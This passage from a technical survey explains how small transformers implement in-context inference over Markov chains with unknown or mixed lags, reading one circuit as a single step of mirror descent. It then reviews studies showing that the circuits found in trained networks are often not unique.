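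The team also compared the learned matrix $W$ with $\log P$ in networks trained on 20 symbols and three examples. The error was 0.35 when they first normalised the rows, but 0.028 when they normalised the columns instead. Columns are the right choice because training does not determine the constant added to each column of $W$. Adding such a constant changes the score of every candidate parent by the same amount, since the child's token is the same for all of them, and the softmax cancels the change.

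That is direct evidence that the second layer looks up log transition probabilities, and it is more precise than a comparison of attention maps. However, the output matrix was fixed in this experiment. When both matrices were trained together, the column error was 0.137, though after only half as many steps. The learned entries were also not negative enough for nearly impossible transitions, whose log probabilities can be around −40. A network with such weights penalizes a candidate too little for a transition that should almost rule it out.

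In these networks, the first layer could use only positions and the second could compare only the copied tokens. This simplified design makes the expected solution easier to find. Standard transformers with MLPs developed similar attention maps, and their attention to the true parents came close to the Bayesian weights. In networks with ten first-layer heads, only four heads clearly copied from the examples, so these networks may have combined the evidence in some other way.

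### Where the exact match fails

The construction relies on one-hot tokens, which let an attention score look up any entry of a table. Wei and colleagues also tested continuous data, in which each token is a vector generated from its parent by

$$x_h = \rho A^\top x_{\text{parent}} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta_h.$$

Here $A$ is a fixed rotation or reflection, $\eta_h$ is Gaussian noise and $\rho$ sets how much of the parent's vector is passed on. Leaving out terms that are the same for all candidates, the log-likelihood of a candidate $x_j$ is

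$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2}\,x_j^\top A\,x_h-\frac{\rho^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\,\|x_j\|^2.$$

An attention score can compute the first term. The second is the squared length of the candidate's vector, which no choice of $W$ can produce from a product of the candidate's vector with the child's. Wei and colleagues proved that a network of the constructed form therefore cannot reproduce the Bayesian weights exactly. The proof does not cover networks that compute the squared length elsewhere, such as in an MLP.

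The trained networks still found the right parents in most cases. With close to 20 examples they performed about as well as Bayesian averaging, but with few examples they did clearly worse. The missing term is a plausible cause, although Wei and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture.

### The unknown lag in two layers

Wei and colleagues state that a minor modification of their construction solves the unknown-lag task, but they do not give the details. The version below is a new derivation and comes from neither paper.

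An unknown-lag sequence has no separate examples, but every earlier token is evidence about the same lag. The first layer can therefore use one head for each past offset instead of one for each example. Head $r$ attends to the position $r$ steps back and copies its token into the current position's residual stream, which already contains the token at offset 0.

The second layer pairs the query's token at offset $r$ with the key's token at offset $r+1$, and uses $\log P$ to score each pair. With $R$ heads, the score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

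$$\text{score}_{ij} = \pm M + \sum_{r=0}^{R-1} \log P_{s_{j-r-1},\,s_{i-r}}$$

where the position term $\pm M$ again rules out everything except the candidates for copying. For lag $k$, the candidate is position $j=i-k+1$, which means that $j-r-1 = i-r-k$. Each pair then consists of a token and the one exactly $k$ steps before it:

$$\text{score}_{i,\,i-k+1} = M + \sum_{r=0}^{R-1} \log P_{s_{i-r-k},\,s_{i-r}}$$

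With $R = i-\hat k$, the sum covers every token that carries evidence about the lag, so it equals $\log L_k$. The constant $M$ cancels, and the softmax returns the exact Bayesian weights $w_k$.

The running example, A A A A B A B A with lags 1 and 2, needs $8-2=6$ copying heads. At position 8, the second layer makes these comparisons:

| Offset in the query | Query's token | Token in the key at position 8 (lag 1) | Probability | Token in the key at position 7 (lag 2) | Probability |
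|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | 0.1 | A | 0.9 |
| 1 | B | A | 0.1 | B | 0.9 |
| 2 | A | B | 0.1 | A | 0.9 |
| 3 | B | A | 0.1 | A | 0.1 |
| 4 | A | A | 0.9 | A | 0.9 |
| 5 | A | A | 0.9 | A | 0.9 |

The products are the exact likelihoods of the two lags, so the odds again favor lag 2 by 729 to 1. The head puts 729/730 of its attention on the B at position 7. If the output matrix applies $P^\top$ directly, the network gives B the exact Bayesian probability of 0.899, compared with 0.886 from the three-layer circuit at $\beta=10$.

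This version is exact only at the last position of a fixed-length sequence. At earlier positions, some offsets point to before the sequence begins, so those heads need another token to attend to, such as a start token that contributes nothing to the score. The network would also need separate copying heads for queries and keys, roughly doubling the number of heads, because the first $\hat k$ tokens may appear in a key but should not count as evidence in a query.

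### Paying for depth with heads

For 128 tokens, five symbols and lags 1, 2 and 3, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Three layers | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in each layer | 1, 3, 1 | 125, 1 |
| Effect of a longer sequence | no more heads | one more head per token |
| Quantity added up | normalised transition probabilities | log transition probabilities |
| Weights on the lags | approximate, depending on $\beta$ | exactly Bayesian |
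| Final width with absolute positions | 2,128 | 33,516 |
| Final width with relative positions | 61 (with heads 1, 1, 1) | 1,260 |

The widths are for disentangled transformers, and the two-layer figures count only the heads needed for the last position. D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed the three-layer network with relative positions. It is so narrow because its second layer reduces the whole history to one average per lag, while the two-layer network has to keep each token of the history until it computes the final score.

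The comparison may explain why the two-layer networks of D'Angelo and colleagues failed. These networks had at most three first-layer heads, so with this method they could have compared only the last three tokens with their candidates. Three heads would be enough in the running example, since the three oldest comparisons are ties, but in general they are far too few. With the same matrix and a true lag of 1, each comparison adds only about 0.18 to the log odds on average, so three bring the odds to less than 2 to 1.

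More heads alone might not have helped, because the queries and keys in those experiments had 32 numbers each, enough for six one-hot tokens from an alphabet of five. A fair test of the two-layer solution would need many more heads and much larger queries and keys, or a much shorter sequence. For example, with eight tokens and two lags, an experimenter could vary the number of first-layer heads from one to six and check whether each extra head lets the network use one more comparison. Gradient descent might not find the two-layer solution even in such a test.

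### Packing a context into one head

MLPs can also reduce the number of layers and heads a transformer needs. The attention-only networks that count what followed a context of $k$ tokens use $k$ first-layer heads, one for each token in the context. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that a two-layer transformer with MLPs, layer normalisation and one head per layer can do the same for any $k$.

Its first-layer head packs the whole context into one vector by attending to the last $k$ tokens with weights proportional to powers of three, so that the oldest token gets the most. For $k=2$, the weights are 0.25 for the previous token and 0.75 for the one before it:

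| Previous two tokens, oldest first | Stored amount of A | Stored amount of B |
|---|---|---|
| A A | 1 | 0 |
| A B | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B A | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B B | 0 | 1 |

Every context has its own mixture, so the second layer can recognise a repeated context by the direction of the vector.

One difficulty is that a key should contain the $k$ tokens before its own position, while the query should contain the last $k$ tokens including the current one. An earlier construction used a separate layer for each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* first replaces the extra layer with a second head in the first layer, and then replaces that head with an MLP. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the weight, so the MLP can identify it with a threshold. The MLP then subtracts that token, rescales the rest and adds the current token, which turns the key's context into the query's.

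Using only two layers requires more numerical precision, since the number of bits per parameter has to grow with the length of the context and the logarithm of the sequence length. Training is also less well understood than representation. The paper's proof that gradient descent finds an induction head covers only chains in which each token depends on the one before it, and it assumes that the MLP already works. In networks trained on chains of order three, the first layer's attention rose towards the third token back, as the construction predicts.

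For the unknown-lag task, this construction still counts whole contexts, so it needs much more data than a network that uses a stored matrix. Its packing method also couldn't simply replace the 125 copying heads. If a query and a key each hold a mixture of many tokens, their product compares every token in one with every token in the other, and the pairs $k$ steps apart can't be separated from the rest. An MLP would have to unpack the tokens first, and with weights that are powers of three, 125 tokens would require about 200 bits of precision.

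## 2026: the same three layers read as a step of optimisation

For sequences with one fixed lag, the three-layer circuit only approximates Bayes' rule. D'Angelo and Flammarion studied a related task in which the same formula is exactly one step of a standard optimisation method.

### A new lag for every token

The task uses the mixture transition distribution, a statistical model from 1985. Each sequence has its own weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ for the lags 1 to $m$, and the weights sum to 1. For every new token, the generator draws a lag with these probabilities, then draws the token from the row of $P$ that belongs to the token that many steps back. The network sees neither the weights nor the lags, so the probability of each token is a mixture:

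$$\Pr(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k\,P_{s_{i-k},\,s_i}$$

As before, every sequence uses the same matrix, but each has new weights, which the network has to estimate from the context. All combinations of weights are equally likely.

The earlier task is the special case in which a single lag has a weight of 1, and a longer context makes it increasingly certain which lag that is. With a mixture, a longer context instead brings the estimates closer to the true weights, which usually give every lag some influence. D'Angelo and colleagues had found that networks trained on fixed lags learned a large $\beta$, which puts nearly all the attention on one past token. Such a network would keep making the same error on a mixture, however long the context.

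D'Angelo and Flammarion chose this model because it combines stored knowledge with inference from the context. With four lags and five symbols, it has 23 free parameters, compared with 2,500 for an unrestricted chain of order four. They suggest that language models may also store simple statistics about pairs of words and use the context to decide which earlier words matter. The task captures only part of this, because a token's influence depends on its distance, not its meaning.

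The best possible prediction uses the average of each weight given the sequence so far. If $n_k$ is the number of tokens that lag $k$ produced, this average is

$$\hat\lambda_k=\frac{1+\mathbb E[n_k]}{T}.$$

The expectation in the formula covers every way of assigning lags to tokens. With four lags and 64 tokens there are $4^{60}$ assignments, about $10^{36}$, so D'Angelo and Flammarion estimated the expectation by random sampling.

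With two lags, a single integral gives the exact answer. In the running example, A A A A B A B A, three of the six comparisons are ties and three favour lag 2. If the lag were fixed, lag 2 would have a probability of 0.999. If the lag changes at every token, the best estimate of lag 2's weight is 0.775, and the probability that the next token is B falls from 0.899 to 0.720. The same tokens are weaker evidence about a mixture, since three draws of lag 2 are quite likely even if lag 1 often applies.

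### Mirror descent

One could instead look for the weights that make the sequence most probable. They maximise the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\lambda)=\sum_{i=m+1}^{T}\log\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k P_{s_{i-k},\,s_i},$$

which has no closed-form solution, so an algorithm has to improve the weights step by step. Ordinary gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient to the current weights, but the result may be negative or fail to sum to 1.

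Mirror descent avoids this. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) describes it as gradient descent with another measure of distance in place of the Euclidean one. For probability weights, the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each step then looks for weights that follow the gradient without moving too far from the current ones:

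$$\lambda^{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\lambda}\left\{\sum_k \lambda_k\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\lambda_k}-\frac1\eta\sum_k\lambda_k\log\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k^{\text{old}}}\right\}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how far the weights move. Solving this with the constraint that the weights sum to 1 gives a multiplicative update:

$$\lambda_k^{\text{new}}=\frac{\lambda_k^{\text{old}}\exp\left(\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\lambda_k\right)}{\sum_j\lambda_j^{\text{old}}\exp\left(\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\lambda_j\right)}$$

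Every weight stays positive, and the denominator makes them sum to 1.

### One step from equal weights

The gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\lambda_k}=\sum_{i=m+1}^{T}\frac{P_{s_{i-k},\,s_i}}{\sum_j\lambda_jP_{s_{i-j},\,s_i}}.$$

If all weights start at $1/m$, the factor $1/m$ comes out of the denominator and leaves

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\lambda_k}=m\sum_{i=m+1}^{T}\tilde p_{i,k}.$$

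The terms of this sum are the normalised transition probabilities that the first layer computes. Each is the probability that lag $k$ produced token $i$, assuming all lags were equally likely beforehand. Statisticians call this the lag's responsibility for the token.

The equal starting weights cancel in the update, so a single step gives

$$\hat\lambda_k=\frac{\exp\left(\eta m\sum_i\tilde p_{i,k}\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(\eta m\sum_i\tilde p_{i,j}\right)}.$$

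This is the formula for $\tilde w_k$ in the three-layer circuit, with $\beta=\eta\,m\,(T-m)$. The constant $\beta$, which set how sharp the choice was, is now a rescaled step size.

In the running example, the responsibilities sum to 1.8 for lag 1 and 4.2 for lag 2, so the gradient components are 3.6 and 8.4. With a step size of $1/3$, the update multiplies the starting weights, both 0.5, by $e^{1.2}$ and $e^{2.8}$. After normalisation, the weights are 0.168 and 0.832.

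### One head per layer

D'Angelo and Flammarion need only one second-layer head because they use relative positions instead of absolute ones. Relative positions enter each head in two places. One set of vectors adjusts the attention score according to the distance between two positions. A second set is attached to the values, so when a head copies from position $j$ to position $i$, it also copies a vector that depends only on $i-j$.

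In the first layer this vector is a one-hot code for the lag. The head's output at position $i$ is therefore

$$\left(\sum_k\tilde p_{i,k}\,e_{s_{i-k}},\ \tilde p_{i,1},\ \dots,\ \tilde p_{i,m}\right).$$

The responsibilities appear in the same order at every position, after the unused blend of tokens, so one second-layer head can average them evenly. At position 8 of the running example, the average is (0.3, 0.7).

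The third layer multiplies slot $k$ by $\beta$ and adds the result to the attention score of the candidate for lag $k$. With $\beta=4$, which corresponds to a step size of $1/3$ here, positions 8 and 7 get scores of 1.2 and 2.8. The attention weights are then the updated mixture weights, 0.168 and 0.832. The output matrix applies $P^\top$ as before and gives B a probability of 0.766.

The second layer excludes the first $m$ tokens by penalising the largest distances. This picks out the right tokens only at the last position of a full-length sequence, so the construction is exact there and slightly inaccurate at earlier positions.

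### How close one step comes to Bayes

D'Angelo and Flammarion proved two results about the step size. The first concerns sequences with little evidence about the weights. Write $g_k$ for the gradient at equal weights and $\bar g$ for its average over the lags. To first order,

$$\hat\lambda_k^{\text{mirror}}\approx\frac1m+\frac{\eta}{m}(g_k-\bar g),\qquad \hat\lambda_k^{\text{Bayes}}\approx\frac1m+\frac{1}{m(m+1)}(g_k-\bar g).$$

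The two estimates agree if $\eta=1/(m+1)$. The proof replaces the log-likelihood with a linear approximation around equal weights and expands both estimates around a gradient of zero. The gradient is never zero, because its components always sum to $m(T-m)$. The expansion still works because adding the same number to every component changes neither estimate, so only the differences between the components for different lags have to be small.

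The running example shows how quickly the agreement fades. The table gives the estimated weight of lag 2:

| Tokens read | Informative comparisons | Exact Bayesian estimate | One step with $\eta=1/3$ | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.720 | 0.744 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.775 | 0.832 | 1 |

After one informative comparison, the two estimates are nearly the same, but then the single step starts to overshoot. Maximum likelihood is much worse on such short sequences because it immediately puts all the weight on lag 2.

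The second theorem concerns longer sequences. The gradient grows with the number of tokens, so with a fixed $\eta$, a long enough sequence would put all the weight on one lag. D'Angelo and Flammarion showed that the curvature of the log-likelihood at equal weights is at most $(T-m)m^2$. A standard rule for stable steps then requires $\eta\le 1/\left((T-m)m^2\right)$, a limit that shrinks as $1/T$. The circuit's step scales this way automatically because the second layer averages instead of summing.

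The theorem shows how the step should scale but gives little guidance on its size. The rule requires the circuit's constant to satisfy $\beta\le 1/m$. With four lags, the largest weight could then be at most 1.28 times the smallest, so the estimate would stay close to the one given by equal weights. The rule guarantees a stable step, but a step larger than it allows can be more accurate.

No single $\beta$ is right for every long sequence either. With the running example's matrix, recovering a true weight of 0.75 takes a $\beta$ of about 14 on lag 2 but about 27 on lag 1, because neighbouring tokens differ less often when lag 1 dominates, which leaves fewer informative comparisons. A one-step estimate therefore has some error even with unlimited data.

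More steps reduce this error, but running them to convergence gives the maximum likelihood weights, which are too extreme when data are scarce. D'Angelo and Flammarion therefore found it better to stop early. They suggest that stopping early acts like a penalty on very unequal weights, although their formula for the penalty has the wrong sign.

### What the trained networks learned

D'Angelo and Flammarion trained disentangled and standard three-layer transformers with one head per layer for 500,000 steps, on fresh batches of 128 sequences. The standard transformers had a residual stream of only 32 dimensions. The experiments used five symbols, three to five lags, and sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens.

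The loss was the squared error of the prediction at the last token. Cross-entropy is normally used with a softmax after the output layer, but the softmax would distort the mixture that the third layer produces unless an MLP first took its logarithm. Because the loss used only the last token, each network needed one $\beta$ instead of a compromise between short and long contexts.

Both kinds of network predicted as well as the construction and the one-step formula at the sequence lengths tested. All of them came close to the Bayesian estimate on short sequences and fell behind it on long ones. This shared weakness suggests that the networks compute something like the formula, since a network that computed the Bayesian average some other way would not be expected to fall behind. However, D'Angelo and Flammarion tuned the step size of the formula and the construction separately for each length.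 The match therefore supports the form of the formula but does not test either theorem's prediction about $\beta$.

The attention maps for four lags and 64 tokens also matched the construction's in their diagonal stripes and their pattern of strong and weak entries. The first layer's weights provide more direct evidence. D'Angelo and Flammarion turned each row of the learned matrix into probabilities and measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corresponding row of $P$. With four lags and 192 tokens, the average divergence was 0.038. For example, one row of $P$ was 0.33, 0.21, 0.35, 0.01 and 0.09, and the network had learned 0.32, 0.27, 0.35, 0.00 and 0.06.

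For three and five lags, the average divergence was between 0.019 and 0.067 in ten of twelve networks. It was close to 0.1 in the other two, which had trained on the longest of these sequences, at 768 tokens. Row-by-row comparison can overstate the error, because the softmax cancels any constant added to a column, but that does not explain the worst case, which was in the network with five lags and 768 tokens. One row there was almost flat, with 0.20 for a transition whose true probability was 0.02, while the other entries in that column were all about three quarters of their true values.

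A conference abstract by D'Angelo and Flammarion states that trained transformers "converge to this solution". The final paper states only that the solutions are consistent with the theory, which fits the evidence better. The paper reports no ablation or patching, so it does not show by intervention that the third layer uses the second layer's averages.

### Deeper networks and further steps

If a three-layer network takes one step of mirror descent, a deeper one might take several. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained five-layer networks from three random starting points and compared their errors with those of repeated mirror descent steps. The networks' errors closely matched those of two steps. On long sequences the results varied between runs, and some networks did slightly better than two steps. D'Angelo and Flammarion stress that they compared only performance and do not claim that the networks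 carry out two steps.

The paper leaves a construction for several steps to future work, and the causal mask is one likely obstacle. The second step needs the term $\sum_j\lambda_jP_{s_{i-j},s_i}$ for every token $i$, with weights estimated from the whole context, but early positions cannot attend to the later tokens used in that estimate. Each position could instead use weights estimated from the tokens up to that point, but this would be a different algorithm, perhaps with similar accuracy.

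### One formula, several algorithms

The three-layer circuit acts as a rough Bayesian selector for a fixed lag, adding probabilities where Bayes' rule would add their logarithms, and it performs an exact step of mirror descent for a mixture. The computation is the same in both cases except for the value of $\beta$ and how positions are tracked.

A third description, expectation–maximisation (EM), fits almost as well. EM is another standard method for models with hidden variables. Its E-step computes the responsibilities under the current weights, and its M-step sets each weight to its average responsibility. In the running example, one round starting from equal weights gives 0.3 and 0.7, the same values that the second layer leaves at position 8. To use these values directly as attention weights, the third layer would need their logarithms as scores, which this construction cannot compute.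 But when the averages are nearly equal, a softmax with $\beta=m$ gives almost the same weights. In the example, $\beta=2$ gives lag 2 a weight of 0.690, compared with 0.7 from EM. *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) describes transformers in general this way, treating the forward pass of each layer as an E-step.

The line between Bayesian inference and optimisation is also not sharp. If the lag is fixed, one step of mirror descent on $\sum_k w_k\log L_k$, from equal weights and with $\eta=1$, gives exactly the Bayesian weights. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* studies a similar problem, where the optimal procedure weights a finite set of candidate regressions exponentially. A softmax over accumulated evidence therefore does not show that a network is optimising rather than inferring. One explanation can also involve both. *Decomposing Prediction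 Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) recounts a hypothesis that larger transformers come closer to Bayesian inference because they can take more steps of gradient descent.

*Attention as Natural Gradient*, a later position paper about AI systems that model their opponents, cites the construction but goes beyond what it shows by interpreting each attention layer as a step of belief updating. In the construction, one update takes all three layers, and only the third layer's attention weights are the updated beliefs.

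### Evidence that could separate the descriptions

Testing the three-layer circuit's outputs cannot distinguish between two descriptions of the same formula, but experiments can show whether a network computes that formula or the exact Bayesian estimate. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) points out that showing a transformer can implement a learning algorithm does not test whether its inference is quantitatively Bayesian. Both that paper and *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) propose tasks whose posteriors can be computed exactly.

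The mixture task with two lags can distinguish mirror descent from exact Bayesian inference. For eight-token sequences in which one, three or six comparisons favour lag 2 and the rest are ties, mirror descent predicts that the log odds of the two attention weights rise in the ratio 1 : 3 : 6. The exact Bayesian log odds are 0.55, 1.24 and 1.81, which rise less than proportionally, so a network with one fixed $\beta$ cannot match all three.

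Changing the training data could show which description better explains the step size. The calculation behind the first theorem extends to other Dirichlet distributions of the weights, although the paper does not do this. If each of $m$ lags has the parameter $\alpha$, the matching step size is $1/(m\alpha+1)$. With four lags, this is $1/5$ for the uniform case, $\alpha=1$, and $1/21$ for $\alpha=5$, where the true weights tend to be nearly equal. A Bayesian account predicts that networks trained on short sequences will take smaller steps when $\alpha=5$, whereas mirror descent alone does not determine the step size. If the prediction held, the Bayesian account would explain the value of $\beta$, and mirror descent would still correctly describe how the network uses it.

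Deeper networks could distinguish mirror descent from EM, because the two treat ties differently after the first step. Suppose the current weights are 0.168 for lag 1 and 0.832 for lag 2, and the next token is equally likely under both lags. In mirror descent, this token adds the same amount to both components of the gradient, so it has no effect on the weights. In EM, it counts as 0.168 of a token for lag 1 and 0.832 for lag 2. An experimenter could look for these quantities in the middle layers of a five-layer network, then patch in a different first estimate and check whether the later values change as they would under either algorithm.

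## Whether the circuit found is the only one

Even if a circuit passes every test, another set of parts in the same network may pass too, or the same parts may be consistent with more than one algorithm. A network retrained from different starting weights may also solve the task with different parts, so a finding about one network may not apply to another.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Even a small transformer has too many subsets of parts to test them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore used MLPs small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They counted a circuit as perfect if it always gave the right answer with every other neuron and connection removed.

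For each of the 85 perfect circuits, the researchers listed the ways to label its neurons with logic gates, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry it out. To test a match, they swapped intermediate values between inputs and checked that the network's output always changed as the algorithm's did. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different ways to assign their steps to neurons.

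The counts rose steeply with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of algorithm placements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The counts of readings are underestimates, because the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had just one reading, and fewer than 2% of networks had just one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but the reduction stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

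### One neuron with two meanings

A published list of 24 readings of a single circuit shows how the ambiguity arises. One neuron in the second hidden layer has three levels of activation, but a logic gate has only two values, so the reader has to choose a threshold:

| Inputs | Activation | Label with threshold 0.777 | Label with threshold 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | middle | 1 | 0 |
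| Different | highest | 1 | 1 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron computes "not both inputs are 1". In one of the readings that use this threshold, the output negates the neighbouring neuron and doesn't depend on this one. With the higher threshold, the neuron computes XOR, and in one reading the output copies it and doesn't depend on the neighbour. These two readings therefore differ on which neuron determines the output.

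Both readings pass because the labels only have to match activations from ordinary runs. Changing one neuron at a time would rule out at least one of them. But interventions don't fully remove the problem, since the 159 placements passed a test based on interventions.

The mirror-descent and Bayesian descriptions of the three-layer circuit give the same value and storage location for every number the circuit computes, so they are not competing explanations in this sense.

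### Whether uniqueness is needed

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their own result, including that an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. They cite a dispute over patching in which one side argued that an intervention could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The other side replied in part that its explanations still supported prediction and control. Physics also has the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

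For anyone who wants a single explanation, they suggest stricter requirements. One could require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. One could also require it to pass several kinds of test at once. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because a quite different explanation may need only one more neuron.

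Combining tests should considerably narrow the set of circuits that pass. The search for perfect circuits tested only whether a circuit could do the task alone. Adding the completeness test would reject any circuit that leaves out a backup able to do the same job. XOR also allows unusually many solutions, since it has only four inputs apart from noise. A circuit for the lag task has to be right on a vast number of sequences, although a transformer also has far more candidate circuits.

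Prediction is also a demanding goal if it includes new kinds of input, where explanations that agree on the training data may differ.

### The weights as a list of actions

A network with three layers and one head per layer can implement the two steps of an induction head in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied which pair the network ends up using.

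They described the weights as a sum of simple actions, each with its own strength. For sequences made of pairs of tokens, a head can make four basic comparisons: it can match the same token, a token's memorised partner, the same position or the preceding position. Its query and key can each use the original contents of the residual stream or information that has passed through earlier heads.

With one head per layer, there are $2^{\ell-1}$ possible routes through the earlier heads to layer $\ell$. The head there has

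$$4\times2^{\ell-1}\times2^{\ell-1}=4^{\ell}$$

possible actions, and the output matrix of an $L$-layer network has $2\times2^L$. That makes $4+16+8=28$ numbers for two layers and $4+16+64+16=100$ for three. The three-layer network in their experiments had roughly 200,000 learnable weights.

Musat and colleagues proved that if the weights start as such a sum, training keeps them that way. The proof uses the same kind of symmetry argument as the group's 2025 proof about induction heads, but the symmetries here are renaming the tokens and shifting the pairs. It makes six assumptions:

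- Memorised pairs of tokens are interchangeable.
- Each pair in the sequence has a random position offset.
- Rare tokens get new embeddings in every sequence, so the network cannot memorise them.
- Token and position embeddings are orthogonal to one another.
- Training adjusts the product of the query and key matrices directly.
- The value and output matrices are fixed, and each head writes to its own part of the stream.

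The last assumption gives the network separate storage, as in a disentangled transformer. The theorem also doesn't show that weights that start elsewhere will move towards this form, although they did in experiments with two-layer networks.

This description would help much less with the lag task. A typical transition matrix has no interchangeable symbols, so the strength of a comparison between two tokens could be different for each of the 25 pairs of five symbols.

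### Three induction heads in competition

The three possible induction heads use only seven of the 100 actions. Two store the previous token, three find a match and two read out the answer:

| Circuit | Previous token stored in | Match found by | Answer read from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | layer 1 | layer 2, using layer 1's copy | layer 2 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | layer 1 | layer 3, using layer 1's copy | layer 3 |
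| Layers 2 and 3 | layer 2 | layer 3, using layer 2's copy | layer 3 |

Musat and colleagues trained several thousand networks on sequences of four pairs followed by a query. All tokens were rare, so only an induction circuit could solve the task. In each network, the match between layers 1 and 2 and the match between layers 2 and 3 each started at a separate random strength between 0 and 0.6. All other strengths started at zero. After every training step, they removed any change outside the seven actions.

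They identified the winning circuit by ablation. From each trained network they built three reduced networks, each with only the three actions of a single circuit, and chose the one with the lowest loss on a fixed set of sequences. This shows which circuit works best alone, but it always produces a single winner, even if the network has learned a blend of circuits.

Which circuit won depended on the starting strengths, but not only on which circuit had the larger one. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own match started out strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 was more likely to win when the match between layers 1 and 2 started out strong, even though it does not use that match. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 won only when both starting strengths were large, including the competing circuit's.

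Musat and colleagues explain this by the parts the circuits share. The two circuits that start in layer 1 both use that layer to store the previous token, so they help each other form. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses layer 2 for storage instead, so it competes with both. If that circuit starts strong, it may slow the growth of the one in layers 1 and 3 and so allow the one in layers 1 and 2 to become dominant. The training curves of 12 networks fit this account, but no experiment tested it by changing one circuit's growth during training.

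The study shows that starting weights can determine which layers a circuit uses when the task doesn't favour any layer. It can't show how often ordinary training produces each circuit, because the researchers varied only two numbers and allowed only these three solutions.

The training data can also affect which circuit grows. In two-layer networks, memorised pairs formed first and then slowed the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries for which the context gives a different answer from the memorised one. Once memorisation is strong and the vocabulary is large, the average gradient for the induction head shrinks by the factor

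$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v.$$

If both shares are 0.1, the factor is 0.19, because memorisation already answers the other 81% of queries.

### Two circuits for two hops

The same group trained two five-layer networks, again with one head per layer, on two-hop chains in which the second link appeared before the first, as in B C … A B … A, where the answer is C. They found each network's circuit by repeatedly cutting the action whose removal hurt performance least. One circuit used layers 1, 2 and 3, and the other used layers 1, 3 and 4.

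In both circuits, layer 1 stores the previous token. In the first circuit, layer 2 copies C from earlier in the sequence to the B next to A. In layer 3, the final A attends to that B and copies C from it. In the second circuit, layer 3 copies C to B and, at the same time, B's position to the final A. Layer 4 then uses that position to attend to B and copy C.

Both circuits therefore look up the second link at B, before the final A uses it. In the network of Guo and colleagues, both lookups happened at the final token, perhaps because A B always came before B C in their sequences, so the B after A could not attend to C.

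Four actions are enough to describe each circuit, but the search also kept some that Musat and colleagues call "aiding" directions:

| Accuracy with | Circuit in layers 1, 3 and 4 | Circuit in layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 possible actions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| The actions the search kept | 0.922 (seven) | 0.844 (five) |
| The four main actions only | 0.594 | 0.719 |

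The main text calls the benefit of the aiding directions marginal, but removing them lowers accuracy by 33 and 12.5 percentage points. The single aiding direction in the second column makes tokens in layer 2 attend less to copies of themselves. A diagram of the four main actions would look like a complete algorithm but leave out much of what makes the network accurate.

### The same task with different inputs

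Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and the first five tokens again, and the model had to predict the target. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. The team extracted three circuits for each combination of model and token source, 75 in total.

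The extraction method started with the full network and removed each edge whose resampling changed the output by less than a set threshold. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Benefit of band-specific edges on other bands, relative to their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
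| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, but the edges found in only one band were not specialised for that band. To test whether the models treat rare and common tokens differently, the team added these edges to the ones common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy, shown in the last column. The extra edges helped almost as much on the other bands as on their own.

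Repeated extractions also produced different circuits that worked equally well. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from a band, yet the circuits did as well on one another's test data as on their own. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many equivalent circuits.

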